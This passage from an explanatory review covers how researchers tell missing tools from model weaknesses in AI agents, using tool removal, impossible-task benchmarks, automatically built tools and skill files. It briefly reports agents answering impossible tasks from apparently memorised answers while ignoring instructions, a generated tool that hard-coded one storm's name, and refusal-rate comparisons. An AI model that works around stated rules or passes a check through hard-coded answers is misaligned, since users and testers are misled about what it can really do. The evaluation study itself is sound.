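For example, one model might book an appointment using a clock and a calendar tool, another using a contacts list and the calendar tool, and a third using the calendar tool alone. Only the calendar tool, which all three used, would be critical. Hiding the critical tools produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible.

Two people who had built agents checked 283 of these, looking for any remaining tool that could replace the hidden ones. They confirmed 268 tasks (94.7%) as impossible. In eight of the 15 errors, a substitute was still available. For example, one task had lost its dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two more, the request already contained the information the hidden tool would have fetched. The reviewers left no clear reason for the other five.

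The substitutes show a weakness of the method, which can't distinguish a tool that all three models need from one they all use out of habit. Running the models again without the tool would be a more direct check, since they might then try the encyclopedia.

It's also unclear how many of the tasks passed the first half of the test, which requires the models to succeed with the tool. Cheng and colleagues say they kept only tasks that all three models had solved. But in their results, GPT-5.5 solved 45.9% of the 209 tasks from one benchmark, API-Bank. That is about 96 tasks, yet they made 184 impossible tasks from that benchmark. Perhaps the models had more attempts when the researchers were looking for critical tools, or the researchers made several impossible versions of one original task.

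Even GPT-5.5, the best of the nine tested models, carried on with nearly a quarter of the impossible tasks. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor helped a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B stopped on 42.2% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on 97.4% when it planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan. A planner has to list what the task needs before any tool runs, which may make a missing tool easier to notice. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so their results can't distinguish a pair that notices missing tools from one that stops too readily. ETOM's rejection scores have the same limitation.

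Models sometimes answered correctly without the hidden tools. Cheng and colleagues count between 223 such tasks (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5-9B). But on all four benchmarks, these counts match the number of tasks each model continued without the hidden tools, so they probably include failed runs. The researchers also read 100 of the runs and found that in 91 the model answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from the public benchmarks.

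The instructions told models not to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge or a workaround, so "impossible" here means impossible under those rules. This is a weaker claim than a capability gap, because a system whose model can answer from memory can still do the task.

A second set of impossible tasks has the same problem in a stronger form. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, took 100 solvable tasks and spoiled each in four ways, for a total of 400 cases. They added contradictory constraints, made the request depend on information the model couldn't get, removed tools, or removed an image. A model passes by refusing to produce a plan. These are the refusal rates for four of the 12 models:

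| Model | Contradiction | Missing information | Removed tools | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61% | 10% | 2% | 44% |

Most of these models are from 2025. The rates vary so much between columns that noticing a missing tool seems to be a different skill from noticing a missing image, and a single score for "knowing when to stop" would hide that difference.

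In the cases with removed tools, however, Sun, Wang and colleagues changed two things at once. They had a language model remove every tool that provides some ability, such as counting, and also rewrite the request to forbid doing the task without a tool. One suggested addition requires the count to come from "a verified counting tool" and bans visual estimates. Without that sentence, a model that can see the photograph could often count the objects itself.

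The rewriting makes the cases more reliably impossible, but a refusal might then be a reaction to the stern wording. To separate the two effects, a tester could give the model the rewritten request with the counting tool still available. A refusal in that test would not be a response to a missing tool.

### What removal can't show

Removing a tool creates a gap whose cause the tester already knows. It can't reveal unknown gaps, because every gap it creates corresponds to a tool that already exists. For example, hiding tools could not have revealed ETOM's smart-home gap, because the catalogue never had a tool for lights.

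Known gaps are still useful for testing a gap finder. For example, a tester could hide 50 tools from ETOM's catalogue, run the proposer and solver again, and count how many of the new gaps they report. The result would probably overstate the gap finder's ability, because a language model is likely to propose needs that developers have already met.

Removing a tool also works reliably only when the set of tools is fixed. An agent that can search the internet for new tools, or write its own, may replace the removed one.

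Even when removing a tool does cause failure, the tester may draw the wrong conclusion about what to build. Most tools do a job and also give the model information about its surroundings, so removing a tool takes away both. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in an agent that answers questions from databases. The agent knows the data by business terms such as "customer region", but the database uses its own names for tables and columns. A translator tool turns a request in business terms into a database query, which is also the only place where the agent can see the database's names.

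The researchers compared the full system (A), the system with no translator (C), and a substitute (S) that only looks up which database name belongs to each business term. The effect of removing the translator then splits in two:

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C),

where each letter stands for a success rate. The first bracket is the value of the translation compared with a plain lookup, and the second is the value of seeing the names.

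With Gemini 3.1 Pro on databases in Google's BigQuery, removing the translator lowered the score by 6.6 points, a difference that could be chance. This small difference was the sum of two large, opposing effects. Seeing the names raised the score by 24.9 points, but using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3.

In another test, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the database's names with meaningless codes so that the agent couldn't guess them. Without the translator, Gemini succeeded 76.8% of the time with the original names but only 22.2% of the time with the codes. The lookup beat the translator in all eight settings they tried, and the difference was statistically significant in six. A developer who only tested removing the translator would have kept it and missed the lookup, which is simpler and works better.

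The same could happen with the dentist's appointment. An assistant that can't find a free afternoon without the calendar tool may only need to see the calendar, and read-only access would be safer than permission to change it.

### Building the missing tool

Supplying a tool can test a gap that nobody created on purpose. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for agents that answer questions about images by searching the web. Its agent starts with eight tools, including text search, reverse image search, a text reader and a tool that runs code.

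The agent, running on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, first attempts 9,174 training questions. A judge marks the answers, and a language model then reads each failed run, along with the correct answer, and chooses one of four labels:

- A new tool is needed.
- The agent used the right tool wrongly.
- The tools worked, but the search results were bad.
- The question is unanswerable.

These labels correspond roughly to the distinctions a gap finder needs. For example, misusing the right tool suggests a gap in the model, and an unanswerable question is a faulty task. But the labels are only opinions. A model that has the answer can easily describe a tool that would have found it, so the first label may be assigned too often.

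Only runs with the first label continue. Software groups similar failures into 500 clusters and takes one failure from each. It then compares the words of the failed question with the description of every existing tool, giving rare words more weight. If the similarity is above 0.40, it treats the gap as covered and skips it. This check is weak because the agent already had most of those tools when it failed, and a tool whose description closely matches the question may still be unable to answer it.

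For each remaining gap, GPT-5 writes a new tool as a Python program, which has to pass two gates:

1. Software scans the code for forbidden operations and runs it once on a dummy input, with a limit of ten seconds.
2. A language model reviews the code and gives it four scores from 0 to 5. They cover whether the inputs really affect the result, whether the description fits a general class of questions, how the code handles bad inputs, and whether the tool suits the original question. The average must be at least 3 and no score may be 0.

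GPT-5 can revise a rejected tool a limited number of times. Software then discards any new tool whose description is too similar to an existing one. The process produced 264 tools in under three hours for $41.44. When the agent answers a new question, it receives the original eight tools and the ten new ones that seem most relevant.

The new tools raised average accuracy for all three models that used them:

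| Model running the agent | Original tools, familiar benchmarks | New tools added | Original tools, other benchmarks | New tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.9% | 50.1% | 26.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.5% | 57.1% | 31.3% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 42.2% |

(The familiar benchmarks are three that also supplied training questions, though the test questions were different. GPT-5's score on them is low partly because it refuses to identify people in photographs.)

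These gains are small. The original eight tools had raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the familiar benchmarks by about 25 points, while the 264 new ones added two. The agent used at least one new tool on 41% of questions from the familiar benchmarks and 16% of those from the other benchmarks. If a missing tool had caused most of the failures, the gains would probably have been larger, unless the new tools were poor.

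The quality of the tools does matter. Sun, Huang and colleagues repeated the process with weaker models writing the tools and tested the results on two benchmarks. These are the scores when Qwen3-VL-8B ran the agent:

| Model that wrote the tools | FVQA | MMSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No new tools | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 55.6% |

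Tools written by the smallest model made the agent perform worse than it did with no new tools, even when the larger models ran the agent. A tester who tried only those tools would have concluded that new tools don't help.

Other choices mattered less. The 8B agent's accuracy on FVQA was 1.5 points lower when the failures came from GPT-5 instead of the 8B model, perhaps because a strong model's failures are less relevant to a weak one. Using 250 or 750 clusters instead of 500 changed the agent's accuracy by less than a point.

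Neither gate runs a new tool on the question that prompted it, so ToolSmith never completes the intervention test for an individual gap. The average gains show that the new tools help as a group. To confirm a particular gap, a tester would have to rerun the failed question several times with the new tool and several times without it, then do the same with similar questions.

Many of these gaps may not be tool gaps, because GPT-5's instructions are to build new tools out of the existing ones instead of calling outside services directly. In one example, the agent had to find the year in which the man in a photograph gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. With the original tools, it searched the web without finding out who he was and attributed the gift to Eric Schmidt. A new tool identified him as Reed Hastings, and one text search then found the year.

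But the agent already had a reverse image search, which identifies what a picture shows, so a workable chain of tools probably existed that the agent failed to use. The new tool made the agent take the steps in the right order, so it seems to have closed a model gap.

### Supplying a rule instead of a tool

Sometimes a system lacks information rather than a tool. Developers often supply information as a skill, a file of written instructions that an agent can consult. In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 216,938 skills and tested when they help.

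For the clearest test, they wrote 260 small tasks, each of which follows an arbitrary rule, such as an invented way of calculating a checksum (a short code used to detect errors in data). Only the accompanying skill explains the rule. Without it, all four models tested scored 0%. Three irrelevant skills of similar length left the score at 0%. With the right skill, three of the models solved nearly everything:

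| Model | Tasks attempted | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 210 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 210 | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 0% | 72% |

Nobody could guess an invented rule, so the zeros aren't evidence of a weakness in the models. An assistant would fail in the same way if it were asked to book "the Friday after next" and had no way to learn today's date.

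Claude Haiku 4.5 still failed 40 of its 142 tasks (28%) even with the rule. The other models' near-perfect scores suggest that the tasks are sound and that the skills explain the rules well enough. The most likely cause is therefore Haiku's ability to apply the rule, which makes this a model gap.

The models attempted different numbers of tasks, so Haiku may have had some harder ones. The results don't show how many of the 40 failures would recur. Some may be slips that disappear on a second attempt or with better elicitation, so a tester should repeat the failed tasks before recording the failures as gaps.

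The irrelevant skills control for prompt length. Adding any skill makes the prompt longer, which can change a model's performance regardless of the skill's content. On 1,979 ordinary programming and data tasks, Haiku scored 87% with no skills, 84% with three irrelevant skills, and 83% with three skills chosen by a keyword search. Most of the drop with the chosen skills therefore probably came from the extra text.

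A tester who supplies a new tool needs a similar control, because the tool's description also lengthens the prompt, and its presence may lead the model to put in more effort or search for longer. The control could be an irrelevant tool with a description of the same length or, more strictly, a tool with the right description that returns nothing useful. If the agent still improves, the tool's output wasn't the reason. The ToolSmith results include neither control.

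### Editing an old skill or creating a new one

An agent can also fail even though it has a relevant skill, because the skill is incomplete or unclear. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this when diagnosing failures. A proposer model reads the agent's failed runs, the correct answers, the existing skills and a record of earlier proposals. It recommends editing an existing skill if that skill should have prevented the failure, or creating a new one if no skill covers the problem.

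Another model then writes the change, and the revised agent attempts a separate set of validation questions. The program keeps a short list of the best versions, and once the list is full, a new version must beat the weakest one to replace it. This is closer to an intervention test than ToolSmith's gates are, because a change is kept only if the agent's results are good enough.

The agent was Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.5. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury reports, its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.8% in the best single run, and to 67.9% after the researchers combined the skills from several runs. On SealQA, where web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

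The evidence for any single edit is weaker. The OfficeQA validation set had only 17 questions, so one extra correct answer could raise the score by almost six points, and some changes may have survived by luck. Alzubi and colleagues also tested each configuration only once, because the runs were expensive.

One of the skills from SealQA tells the agent to check at least three independent sources and to try at least three different searches before giving up. On a sample of 128 questions from a third benchmark, BrowseComp, this skill raised accuracy from 43.5% to 48.8%, a gain of about seven questions. The skill gave the agent no new information about the subject and no new access. As with the hint about listing the coming Fridays, the agent could apparently do more than its first attempts showed. The original failures fit EvoSkill's term "missing skill", but building another search tool would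 have been the wrong response.

### When a new tool gives a misleading result

A new tool can fix a failure just because the answer is written into its code. ToolSmith forbids fixed answers to prevent this, but one rejected tool had a milder form of the problem. It was described as finding the wind speed of any hurricane, but its code searched for the name "Ernesto", taken from the question that had prompted the tool, so it would have failed on every other storm.

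A second experiment by Sha and colleagues has a related problem. They asked the four models for specific values, such as the dose of a chemical, that appear in 18 real skills from their library. Scores rose from 0% to between 61% and 78% when the models received the right skill, but this shows only that they could find and copy the values from it. Testing a tool or skill on questions that its maker never saw gives much better evidence of a general ability.

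The same experiment shows how supplying something can suggest a gap where none exists. All 18 skills were already in the library, but the models still scored 0% because the keyword search looked only at titles and returned irrelevant skills. Giving the models the right skill fixed the search problem, but it didn't show that the library had lacked the skill.

A gap can pass the intervention test even when the catalogue already contains a tool for the task. Suppose an assistant can't get a paper letter delivered because its search misses the tool listed under "direct mail fulfilment". A developer adds a new tool called "send a letter", and the assistant succeeds. When the developer removes the tool, the assistant fails again. The test shows only that the assistant lacked a tool it could find and use, so a thorough search of the catalogue is still necessary.

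The opposite mistake is to reject a real gap because the new tool was badly built. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent solved 45.5% of a set of tasks without skills, 42.9% with skills it had written itself, 56.4% with skills written by people, and 60.7% with skills that another program had repeatedly tested and improved. A tester who supplied only the self-written skills would have missed that better instructions could help the agent. *SkillsBench* (2026), which introduced these tasks, also found that many failures happen after the agent has opened the right skill.

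Calling the tool without the agent helps separate these cases. For the living-room request, a tester could set up a simulated home and write a short script that uses the new tool to switch on the lights and set the temperature to 22°C. If the script fails, the tool needs repair, and the tester can infer little about the agent from its failure. If the script works but the agent repeatedly leaves the lights off, there is probably a model gap as well.
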